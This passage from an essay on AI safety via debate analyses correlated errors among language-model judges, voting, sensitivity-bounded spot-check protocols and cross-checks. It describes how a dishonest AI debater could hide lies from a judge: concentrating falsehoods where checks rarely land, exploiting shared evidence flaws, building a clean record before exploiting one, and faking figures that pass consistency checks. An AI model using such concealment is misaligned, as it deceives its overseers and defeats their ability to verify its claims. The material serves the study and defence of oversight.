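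Safety engineers also combine whole arguments, which is closer to what a proponent does in a debate. A "multi-legged" argument supports one safety claim in several ways, for example by testing the software and by formally verifying it. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) connects this practice to the long-standing use of intellectual diversity to limit human error. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright) notes that the informal justification for such arguments resembles the one for multi-version software. It models an idealised example with a network of conditional probabilities to calculate how much confidence a verification leg adds to a testing leg.

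How often two legs fail together depends on what they share. Suppose an unsafe system passes testing 10% of the time and verification 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. But if half of the wrong passes on each leg come from specification mistakes that mislead both, it passes both about 5.3% of the time. The second leg then cuts the risk roughly in half, instead of by the factor of ten expected if the errors were independent.

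### How often language models err together

In a debate between AI systems, language models would write the decompositions and perhaps also simulate the judge. Different language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture.

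Narrower tests also suggest that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident errors on difficult science questions. But one of the comparisons behind this finding used only 12 questions that both got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

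Agreement on a wrong option is an imperfect measure for debate, because a verdict of true or false can be wrong in only one way. How often both verdicts are wrong matters more. Kohli measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. Kohli took the majority human label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%.

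When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Some of this gap may come from ambiguous sentences on which the models shared a defensible reading that differed from most people's. But even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99.

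Kohli also tested whether the result depended on the prompt by changing it in the same way for all nine judges. Rewording the prompt left the effective number of votes at 2.17, and reversing the order of the labels left it at 2.15. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges for variety did not help either. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets, but that comparison probably favors the humans, since their own majority defined the correct answer.

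Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why different model families add so little. They studied 15 models from five families and counted how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

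The first term is the overlap that independence predicts, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. One set of tests used simple classifiers to read truth judgments from the models' internal activity. In those tests, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

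Accuracy can matter as much as diversity. If both models accept 10% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting both error rates to 8% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 also reduces it to 3.3%. Choosing a much weaker model for the sake of variety may therefore increase shared errors.

Averages over pairs also don't show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models. Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong in 17 of 330 cases (5.2%), while standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted just over 2%. Seventeen cases is a small sample, and some could reflect errors in the answer key rather than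 shared mistakes. Still, by that scoring, no vote among these models could be right more than 94.8% of the time, because a vote can only choose an answer that at least one model has given.

### The judge is a shared cause too

Decompositions that use separate evidence can still fail together, because one judge usually evaluates all of it. Unlike a momentary slip, which affects one ruling, a misconception affects every ruling that depends on it. For example, a judge who believes that correlation shows causation will accept weak causal arguments from ten different datasets.

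This is why UK AISI treat random and systematic errors differently in their safety case. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask for a limit only on systematic errors. If a model replaces the human judge, they need to limit both how far the human departs from the truth and how far the model departs from the human. Kim and colleagues found that when they used one language model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A judge and a proponent built from similar models could share errors in the same way.

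In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed changing the rules of debate so that an argument has to withstand such errors. He assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The opponent may overturn the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when some argument survives every permitted choice of set. Irving was less sure what happens with realistic limits on computation. Since nobody could write out the whole set, the debaters would consult a saved copy of the opponent to learn whether a given question is in the set.

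This rule doesn't require independence. If several decompositions depend on the accident register, the opponent can defeat them all by overturning the judge's answers about the register. But ordinary voting helps little under this rule. Suppose the limit ε applies to the pieces of evidence in a single tree, a reading that favours the proponent. In the tree with 81 essential leaves, the opponent needs to overturn one answer, or 1.23% of the total. If each leaf has three pieces of evidence and follows the majority, the opponent needs to overturn two of 243, or only 0.82%. As the number of pieces per leaf grows, the figure falls towards 0.62%. Voting makes this tree easier to break because the opponent can use the whole allowance on one leaf.

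Arguments withstand errors better when no single subclaim is essential. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug still holds even if a sixth of all the studies are badly flawed.

The phrase "a fraction ε of questions" also has no definite meaning until the distribution of questions is specified. Irving discusses two candidates, the natural distribution of questions that people ordinarily face and the distribution of questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. These could be very different, because debaters may learn to ask strange questions that people almost never encounter. A judge could be right on 99% of ordinary questions and wrong on most of the strange ones. Researchers can observe what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. Under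 either distribution, the limit on the judge's errors is still an assumption.

A reader of the proposal made this point with an analogy in which the judge is an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, the debate is about one program, and ε is measured over all programs. The opponent can overturn every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the total. The proponent can then win only by proving, without the oracle, whether the program stops. The same could happen with an ordinary claim, such as one about a speed limit, if ε is measured over everything people might ask, because the questions relevant to that claim are also a tiny fraction of the total.

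Another objection was that no experiment can establish ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that extra resources, such as teams of experts with more time, sometimes yield more accurate answers to compare with the judge's. If researchers also know the relevant distribution, this comparison gives them some information about ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks they care about, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much error a useful debate can tolerate, but the judge's actual error rate might be higher.

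### Why single questions cannot reveal shared errors

A judge can't detect a common cause by checking each piece of evidence separately. Suppose three pieces are each wrong 1% of the time, either independently or always together. Testing any one piece gives the same 1% error rate in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires looking at several pieces at once and knowing the right answer. Agreement alone can mislead, because evidence with shared errors is worse but looks more consistent. The three pieces agree about 97% of the time if their errors are independent and 100% of the time if their errors are fully shared.

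Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn in their June 2025 paper that the independence condition in their voting theorem "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", which here means by putting questions to the judge. Someone has to know how the evidence was produced. In the speed-limit example, they have to know how the police compile the register to see that the two decompositions share a weakness.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum for their shared errors. But without an answer key, two models that accept only the false claim look the same as two that accept only the true one. The method can therefore prove that models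 share errors, but a low count is not evidence that their errors are independent.

Shared flaws matter for safety because voting can let a false claim win. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest proponent needs a stable argument to win, but an honest opponent can beat a false claim whether or not the argument is stable. Without stability, the protocol may be useless for a question, but it does not produce a false answer. With voting, the debaters argue about whether most of the evidence supports each part of the claim, rather than about the claim itself. If the evidence shares a flaw, most of it may support a false claim, and an opponent who honestly admits this loses.

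UK AISI make the same point in terms of the computation that debate is supposed to speed up. If developers replace an unstable computation with a stable one, their safety case must also claim that the two produce approximately the same outputs. When voting is what makes the computation stable, that claim depends on independence, which is then needed to avoid false answers as well as to get useful ones.

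### Possible remedies

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* proposes auditing past debates to estimate r, the correlation between errors in different pieces of evidence. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can rise far above its average, then gives an upper bound on how often a majority vote over k pieces fails. If each piece is wrong with probability η < ½, the bound is V/(V + (½ − η)²), where V = η(1 − η)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k is the variance of the fraction of pieces that are wrong. The bound holds whatever causes the correlation, so an auditor doesn't have to discover what the pieces share.

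If many pieces are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.01, the ceiling on the vote's failure rate is 0.04%, which could be good enough to use. At 0.39, the average correlation that Kohli measured among model judges, the ceiling is 1.6%, which is worse than the error rate of a single piece. The true failure rate may be well below the ceiling. For instance, if all the pieces always fail together, the ceiling is about 4%, but the vote fails 1% of the time.

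An auditor would need something like 100,000 cases with trustworthy answers to establish that a correlation is as low as 0.01. With 1% error rates, two independent pieces are both wrong in about 10 of those cases, and two pieces with a correlation of 0.01 in about 20. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* also warns that a patient adversary could build up a clean record before exploiting a shared flaw. Training can make a clean record misleading even without such a plan, because earlier debates came from a different version of the proponent.

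Requiring diversity takes less work, and Chen found that it helps when the combined models are equally good. But the measurements above suggest that choosing models from different companies changes too little. Using different kinds of evidence looks more promising, such as hospital records and police records, or a machine-checked proof and a set of tests. A dishonest proponent told to supply three different decompositions can pick three that look different but share the same flaw. The rules could instead let the opponent name the dataset or method for one of them, although an opponent might then demand evidence that doesn't exist.

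The debaters could also argue about whether the decompositions are independent, an option that Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open. This risks a regress, because the claim "these three decompositions share no serious weakness" itself needs support. If the proponent supports it with several arguments, someone has to ask whether those arguments are independent, and the same judge has to decide.

The regress is less of a problem when the opponent can point to a specific shared premise. "Both comparisons use the police register" is a narrow claim that a judge can check quickly. Once the opponent has established it, the proponent can defend the register's reliability once, as its own subclaim, and the judge can stop counting the two comparisons as separate support for it. This works only for shared premises that the opponent can find. If a dishonest proponent has hidden the common flaw well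 enough, the opponent may suspect that the decompositions depend on each other but be unable to say how.

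## Do several decompositions make a hidden flaw easier to find?

Voting corrects honest mistakes because two of them seldom occur in the same vote. But a dishonest proponent who wants to win a vote among three copies will lie in exactly two of them, and put each lie where the opponent is least likely to find it.

An opponent who can't tell which subclaims are false can still check one at random at each level. The chance of catching a lie this way depends on what share of the proponent's answers must be false, so extra decompositions help these random checks only if they raise that share.

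### How many lies a false conclusion needs

Suppose a proponent defends a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and everyone agrees that a majority is enough. If the assumption is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are lies. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random then has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of finding a lie. If the proponent claims the support of only 50 papers, a single lie is enough to create a false majority, and a random check finds it 2% of the time.

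Li and colleagues measure how hard a flaw is to find with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It comes from query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm must read to be sure of an answer. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the definition to Tal (2013) and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016). In a debate, 1/ρ is the chance that the best possible spot check hits a lie when the proponent has placed the lies as cleverly as possible. A high ρ therefore means that a flaw is easy to hide.

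To define ρ exactly, take a combining rule and the proponent's answers to the q subclaims. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing exactly those answers would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive set B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every subclaim the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

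This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. A majority vote among three subclaims, all claimed true, is small enough to solve by hand. Reversing any two answers reverses the result, so each of the three pairs is sensitive. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so giving every pair weight ½ brings each subclaim to its limit of 1. The total weight is then 1.5, the highest possible, so ρ = 1.5. The word "fractional" refers to these partial weights. With whole-number weights, only one pair could be given weight 1, because any two pairs share a subclaim.

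Every linear program has a companion program, called its dual, with the same optimum. Here the dual gives each subclaim a weight t_i of zero or more and minimizes the sum of the weights, while requiring every sensitive set to have a total weight of at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the original program as packing sensitive sets and the dual as hitting them. The opponent can choose which subclaim to check at random, in proportion to the dual weights. In the vote among three, each subclaim gets weight ½, so the opponent should pick each with equal probability. The weights sum to 1.5, so this finds a lie at least 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the time. This matches a direct count, since a liar needs to lie about two of the three subclaims.

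If all q subclaims must be true, each one is a sensitive set by itself and can have weight 1, so ρ = q. If only a majority must be true, let a be the share of subclaims that the proponent claims are true. A proponent who is lying about the majority must lie about a share of at least a − ½ of the subclaims, so when there are many subclaims, ρ is about a/(a − ½). That is 4 when a is two thirds, 2.25 when a is 90%, and 2, the minimum, when the proponent claims that every subclaim is true. If the proponent claims that only 50 of 99 are true, ρ is 50.

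The best weights aren't always equal. Suppose a claim holds only if a dataset is genuine and most of 99 studies support the claim. The proponent says the dataset is genuine and 66 of the studies support the claim. A fake dataset would be enough to overturn the conclusion, so the dataset gets weight 1. The proponent would have to be wrong about at least 17 of the 66 studies to lose the majority, so each of them gets weight 1/17. Then ρ is about 4.9, and the opponent should use roughly a fifth of the checks on the dataset and the rest on the studies.

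*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a simpler measure that treats all answers alike. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same no matter which fraction ε of its answers are wrong. An AI system can then prove the result without an opponent, to a checker who looks at about 1/ε answers. In the dataset example, one wrong answer in a hundred can change the result, so this method needs at least a hundred or so checks, about twenty times as many as we would estimate from ρ.

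Scientists who combine many studies often repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as an everyday test of whether an argument is stable. This test is weaker than a limit on ρ because it can only detect a single decisive study, and a liar may use several. A claim with 51 supporting papers out of 99 keeps its majority whichever paper is left out, but its ρ is 25.5.

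### A debate built on spot checks

Li and colleagues turn the dual weights into a set of debate rules. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a combining rule, a depth d and a limit ρ. At each level:

1. The proponent breaks the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. Under the combining rule, these answers have to give the answer that the proponent has already claimed, or the proponent loses.
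2. The opponent solves the linear program for these answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit, the proponent loses for making an oversensitive argument.
3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, in proportion to the dual weights, and the proponent has to defend the answer just given for it.

After d levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim, and the proponent wins if the ruling matches the answer. The proponent loses if it offers a decomposition that isn't plainly valid. Otherwise, a dishonest proponent could list 99 true papers that are irrelevant to the claim, and no spot check would find a false one.

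Given a judge who rules correctly, an honest proponent always wins under these rules as long as it has a decomposition within the limit at every level and the right answer to every subclaim. The opponent only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, whereas in the original debate proposal it has to work out which subclaim is false, which may be much harder than writing the argument was.

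To see why a lie gets caught, suppose the proponent's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims the proponent has answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have produced the correct conclusion. Correcting the answers in B changes the conclusion from wrong to right, so B is a sensitive set, and its dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so the opponent's random draw lands in B with probability at least 1/ρ. When it does, the proponent has to defend a wrong answer at the next level too. After d levels, the judge sees a wrong answer with probability at least ρ^−d.

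The guarantee holds however well the proponent has hidden the flaw. This is the main reason to use the method against obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. The guarantee also holds for every false claim, whereas the earlier prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees good results only on average over many questions.

The table applies this to a tree of width 99 and depth 3, which has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The rule and margin are assumed to be the same at every level.

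| Combining rule and claimed answers | ρ | One debate catches a lie at least once in | Debates needed to catch a lie 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 2.9 million |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 50 | 125,000 | 374,000 |
| Majority, two thirds true | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| Majority, 90% true | 2.25 | 11.4 | 33 |

In the first row, following a random path through the tree is no better than picking a leaf at random, and 2.9 million debates require more rulings than going through every leaf once. With a two-thirds majority at each level, the judge makes 191 rulings instead of 970,299.

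Few real arguments have a wide majority at every level. Most papers in a field may support a claim, but each paper is sound only if its data, method and calculations are all sound. In this example, the sensitivity is 4 at the top level and 3 at the level below. Sensitivities multiply, so a debate through both levels catches a lie at least one time in 12. A single level with high sensitivity therefore lowers the guaranteed detection rate for the whole debate.

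The theorem also assumes that the judge rules correctly. If the judge gets 1% of rulings wrong at random, an honest proponent of a true claim has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates, so a single loss is poor evidence of a lie. The judge would have to compare how often proponents lose. They lose 1% of debates when the claim is true and, in the worst case, about 2.5% when it is false. Telling these rates apart takes several hundred debates.

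### Could a cleverer protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better than this. Their bound applies even when the opponent is honest and works with the judge, and both can see the entire tree and talk to the proponent as much as they like. If every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker still needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d rulings to be right with probability 1 − δ. For a 95% success rate in the tree where ρ^d is 64, the minimum is 58 rulings, compared with 191 for repeated debates.

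This argument reverses the previous one by using the packing weights w_B to place lies at random. A liar who picks a sensitive set with probability proportional to its weight makes each subclaim false with probability at most 1/ρ. The liar does this at the top, then again inside each subclaim picked there, and so on down. Each leaf is then false with probability at most ρ^−d, yet the top claim is always wrong. A checker who asks m questions hits a false leaf with probability at most mρ^−d, however the checker chooses the questions. A checker who hits none sees exactly what an honest tree would have shown.

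The theorem assumes that each leaf is a different question for the judge. If all the leaves were the same question, one ruling would settle them all. The theorem also assumes that the judge is a black box, meaning that nobody can learn the judge's answers except by asking. In the proof, the liar can use any pattern of answers at the leaves, but in a real argument many patterns are impossible. For example, a program can't depend on two different versions of a library in the same place. The theorem doesn't cover a checker who uses such connections between leaves.

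Li and colleagues conclude that progress beyond ρ^d requires giving up the black-box assumption. Computer scientists have used algebraic encodings to do this for ordinary computations. Applying the same methods to human judgment would require something like reading the code that produces it. Li and colleagues consider this implausible, but they think some other relaxation of the assumption might work.

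### Copies and margins

The last two sections were about k decompositions of one claim, each with q subclaims that must all be true, and a majority vote among the k results. Li and colleagues don't work out this arrangement's sensitivity, but it follows from their definition.

Let k be odd, and suppose the proponent claims that every subclaim is true. To reverse the vote, a liar has to spoil (k + 1)/2 of the decompositions, and one false subclaim is enough to spoil each. Every sensitive set therefore contains at least (k + 1)/2 subclaims, so a weight of 2/(k + 1) on each subclaim satisfies the dual. There are kq subclaims, which makes the total 2kq/(k + 1). A liar can reach this limit by choosing at random which decompositions to spoil, and which subclaim to falsify in each. Hence

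ρ = 2kq/(k + 1).

This equals q when k = 1, rises to 1.5q when k = 3, and approaches 2q as k grows, so it is never below q. With three subclaims per decomposition, going from one decomposition to three raises the sensitivity from 3 to 4.5, which lowers the guaranteed hit rate of a spot check from 33% to 22%. The other voting rules don't help either. If only one of the k decompositions has to succeed, ρ is exactly q, and if all k must succeed, it is kq.

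The formula is the same if the proponent supports each of the q subclaims with k pieces of evidence and takes the majority for each. In the earlier tree with 81 leaves, three-way votes at every level brought the error from independent mistakes at the leaves down to about two in a billion billion. Against a liar, the same votes raise the sensitivity of each level from 3 to 4.5. One debate through the original tree has at least a 1 in 81 chance of catching a lie, but with votes the guaranteed chance falls to about 1 in 410. Voting also made the tree easier to break under Irving's rule for a judge's errors.

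These figures are somewhat pessimistic for whole decompositions. The linear program includes the case where a liar spoils two of three decompositions and leaves the third entirely true. But if the subclaims of each decomposition imply the claim, this can't happen when the claim is false, because a decomposition with only true subclaims would make the claim true. All three must then contain a flaw, and a random check finds one at least 1/q of the time. This is the same rate as for a single decomposition, so the extra decompositions make a flaw neither harder nor easier to find. The pessimistic figure still applies to pieces of evidence, since one piece can be sound while the other two mislead.

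Surplus evidence, or more support than the conclusion needs, does raise the hit rate. Suppose a debater claims that nine subclaims are all true. If they are arranged as three decompositions of three with a vote among the decompositions, a liar needs only two lies, and the sensitivity is 4.5. If the conclusion instead follows whenever any five of the nine are true, a liar needs five lies, and the sensitivity is 9/5, or 1.8. A random check then finds a lie at least 56% of the time.

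This second arrangement is available only if the claim follows from any five. Nine surveys of the same population might qualify, but nine steps in a trace through a program don't, because a trace with four wrong steps proves nothing, and copying the trace doesn't change that. The margin comes from the subject matter, and an honest proponent can't create it by arguing differently. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a true claim, the honest proponent has to say so, and loses under any limit below 50. A dishonest proponent can invent a bigger margin, but claiming that 90 papers support the claim when only 49 do takes 41 lies, and checking one of the 90 at random finds a lie 46% of the time.

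It isn't known how often important questions allow such a margin. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They list a theory of this as an open problem. By the formula above, repetition alone won't make a task robust to a liar who chooses which answers are wrong, although it still helps against people's occasional mistakes.

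*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, also leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. In the comments, Barnes finds it plausible that honest debaters in the trials with people could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau proposes testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for an answer would look like. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so checking the mathematics wouldn't help.

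Barnes also points out that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a debate yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. The quantity ρ^d expresses the same trade-off. Two levels with a sensitivity of 8 are as good as three levels with a sensitivity of 4, since both give 64. A short argument with a thin margin can therefore be easier to check than a long one with a wide margin.

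### Why voting looked better in 2025

The June 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contained a theorem that voting makes arguments stable. This seems to contradict the formula for copies only because the two results define stability differently.

The 2025 definition of ρ-stability used conditional error rates, so it covered only cases in which the probability of each subclaim was off by less than ε whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using marginal error rates, which describe each subclaim by itself and allow the errors to be related in any way. An argument is now ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most a fraction ρε of the time.

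This is the same ρ as in the linear program. We can give each set of subclaims whose joint failure would overturn the conclusion a weight equal to the probability that exactly this set fails, divided by ε. The weights of the sets containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1, because that subclaim fails with probability at most ε. The weights are therefore permissible in the linear program, so their total is at most ρ.

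The corrected definition allows a vote among three copies to be wrong much more often. Suppose ε is 1%. Under the 2025 definition, the vote is wrong in only about 0.03% of cases, as with independent errors. Under the corrected definition, each of the three possible pairs can fail together in a separate 0.5% of cases. The vote is then wrong 1.5% of the time, even though each copy, which belongs to two pairs, is wrong only 1% of the time. The 2025 definition excluded this case because, once one copy is wrong, each of the others is wrong half the time.

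Under the corrected definition, no combining rule can have a ρ below 1 unless its conclusion never depends on the answers. For any other rule, some set of wrong answers overturns the conclusion, and those answers might all be wrong together a fraction ε of the time. The conclusion is then wrong as often as the subclaims. So if errors can occur in any combination, the error rate cannot shrink at every level, contrary to the 2025 theorem, and a good decomposition can only keep it from growing quickly.

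The correction made the definition more permissive in another way. Barnes had objected that the 2025 version ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Li and colleagues' rules allow these arguments if the designers set the limit high enough, but each such level multiplies the number of debates by q.

A designer's choice of definition depends on what causes the errors. Conditional rates describe separate measurements with separate faults, where voting corrects errors as intended. Only marginal rates allow for a proponent who chooses where to lie and can therefore make errors coincide at will.

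### Letting the opponent choose the decomposition

So far we have assumed that the opponent knows nothing about where the lies are. A real opponent usually knows something, and may find a flaw much more easily in one argument than in another. Several decompositions can then help in a way that ρ doesn't measure.

If the subclaims of every decomposition imply the claim, then a false claim means each decomposition has at least one flaw. The proponent has to hide all these flaws, while the opponent may need to find only one. For example, a reviewer who can't follow the trace through a large software change might see at once that one of the tests doesn't test what its name suggests. Suppose the opponent has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in any given decomposition, independently of the others. With three decompositions, the chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. The debate still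 follows only the decomposition that the opponent picks, so the judge's work doesn't increase.

This advantage depends on the voting rule. The opponent has a 66% chance of defeating the claim if refuting one decomposition is enough. The chance falls to 22% if the opponent must refute a majority of the three, which is lower than the 30% for a single decomposition, and to 3% if it must refute all three. The "all must succeed" rule therefore gives the opponent the most from this choice, but it is also the hardest on honest proponents.

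A designer could soften this by accepting fewer decompositions and letting the proponent withdraw weak ones before the debate starts. But a dishonest proponent would then withdraw the ones with visible flaws.

The opponent's choice of decomposition can also be combined with spot checks. Suppose the opponent has no idea where any of the flaws are, and the three decompositions lead to trees in which a random path catches a lie at least once in 81, 64 and 11 debates respectively. The opponent should always choose the third. Adding one decomposition with a wide margin to two delicate ones makes a liar much easier to catch, as long as the liar can't win using only the other two. The added decomposition must also be valid, and it isn't if all its evidence comes from one faulty source.

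The decompositions may again not be independent, because a dishonest proponent chooses which ones to offer and can choose three whose flaws are hard to find for the same reason. In the earlier cryptographic example, where the proponent falsely claims that x is prime, the proponent can group the possible factors by size, by their last three digits, or by the sum of their digits. Each decomposition contains a false subclaim. To identify it, the opponent has to know something about an actual factor, and an opponent who had found a factor could refute all three. If the opponent has a 30% chance of finding a factor, offering three decompositions instead of one doesn't raise that chance.

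A different kind of decomposition would end that debate immediately. If the rules required the proponent to claim that x passes a fast test for primes, the opponent could run the test and show the judge that x fails.

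## What can be learned by checking sibling subclaims against each other?

The claims that x fails a primality test and that x has no factors cannot both be true. Cross-checks are meant to catch conflicts like this between a debater's answers in different parts of the tree. A debate along a single path rarely reveals them because the judge reads only one branch.

### What a cross-check can compare

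The check that takes the least work compares a claim with its own subclaims, as Li and colleagues require at every level of their debate. A program can do this without knowing whether any of the answers are true. The check doesn't catch a lie, because a liar can always pass by giving a false answer to a subclaim as well, but it does prevent the liar from answering every subclaim correctly. For example, a proponent who has claimed that there are nine primes up to 20 cannot then give the correct counts for 1 to 10 and 11 to 20, because each is four and they add up to eight.

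A check can also compare sibling subclaims. Some siblings rely on the same fact, as when a trace and a set of tests both depend on the library version. Others cannot both be true, such as the claims that an engineer spent all morning inspecting a bridge and that the same engineer was at a meeting across town at ten. Someone has to choose which siblings to compare in a wide decomposition, since 99 subclaims form 4,851 pairs.

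If debaters assign probabilities to sibling subclaims, those probabilities must be consistent with each other. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who argues that A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure that at least one of them is false but doesn't know which, and considers each 50% likely. If the judge treats the two claims as independent, these figures imply a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore make each probability conditional on the earlier claims. The honest debater gives A 50%, and gives B 0% if A is true, so the chance that both are true is zero.

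Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so the debaters also need a score for accuracy. Barnes and Christiano use a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the best average score. Rewarding whoever comes closer in each case would favor exaggeration. If a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, that figure comes closer 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, compared with an honest debater, the dishonest one gains 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses 5.3 points the other 2%.

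In the last kind of check, a copy of a debater answers a question without having seen the rest of the debate. This check is harder for the debater to prepare for, because the copy doesn't know which other answers it has to match.

### Nine figures in a table

A small table shows how much sibling checks can find. Suppose auditors have confirmed what a city spent in total on each service and in each district, and a proponent supplies the nine figures behind those totals. The correct table, in millions of dollars, is:

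| | North | South | East | Trusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 |
| Schools | 60 | 45 | 55 | 160 |
| Parks | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Trusted total | 120 | 80 | 105 | 305 |

If the proponent writes 50 instead of 45 for schools in the South, the schools row adds up to 165 and the South column to 85. Both totals are 5 too high, and the row and column cross at the wrong figure, so a reader can correct it to 45 without looking up what the schools spent.

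This works only if a single figure is wrong. If two figures in different rows and columns are each 5 too high, two rows and two columns don't match their totals. They cross in four places, and the errors could be at either pair of opposite corners. If two figures in the same row are wrong, one 5 too high and the other 5 too low, the row still adds up correctly. Two columns don't, but the totals don't show which row contains the errors.

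A dishonest proponent can pass every check. If it adds 10 to roads in the North and schools in the South, and subtracts 10 from roads in the South and schools in the North, every total stays the same. The altered table shows the South spending more on schools than the North, 55 against 50, when the South actually spends 45 and the North 60. Many other false tables would pass too. The six row and column totals impose only five independent conditions on the nine figures, because the rows and the columns must add up to the same grand total. The proponent can therefore choose four of the figures freely.

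The totals still make lying harder. An altered row or column needs at least two false figures to match its total, so a lie needs at least four to pass. A judge who looks up one of the nine figures at random then finds a false one at least 4/9 of the time. Without the totals, a liar could alter a single figure, and the judge would find it 1/9 of the time.

How much protection this gives depends on the claim under debate. The rectangle of false figures doesn't change the grand total. To defend a grand total of 315, the proponent would have to contradict at least one trusted row total, because those totals add up to 305. The trusted totals are therefore enough to settle any dispute about the city's overall spending, but not every dispute about schools in the South. If the totals also came from the proponent, they wouldn't be enough for either, because the proponent could add 10 to one figure,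 its row total, its column total and the grand total, and every sum would still work.

### Lies that fit together

If sibling answers fail a consistency check, at least one of them is false, but the check often doesn't show which. Passing the check doesn't prove that any of them is true. In the earlier example from formal logic, a liar defends F by asserting "A" and "if A, then F". These two statements never contradict each other, so comparing them doesn't expose the lie.

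Barnes and colleagues describe a lie that passes every comparison between a claim and its subclaims. Two debaters count how many numbers in a long range have some property. They can count exactly in short ranges but can only estimate in longer ones, although they know the correct total for the whole range. The liar claims eight more than that total. It estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates equally until they add up to the false total, which makes each half about four too high. It does the same for the quarters, and so on.

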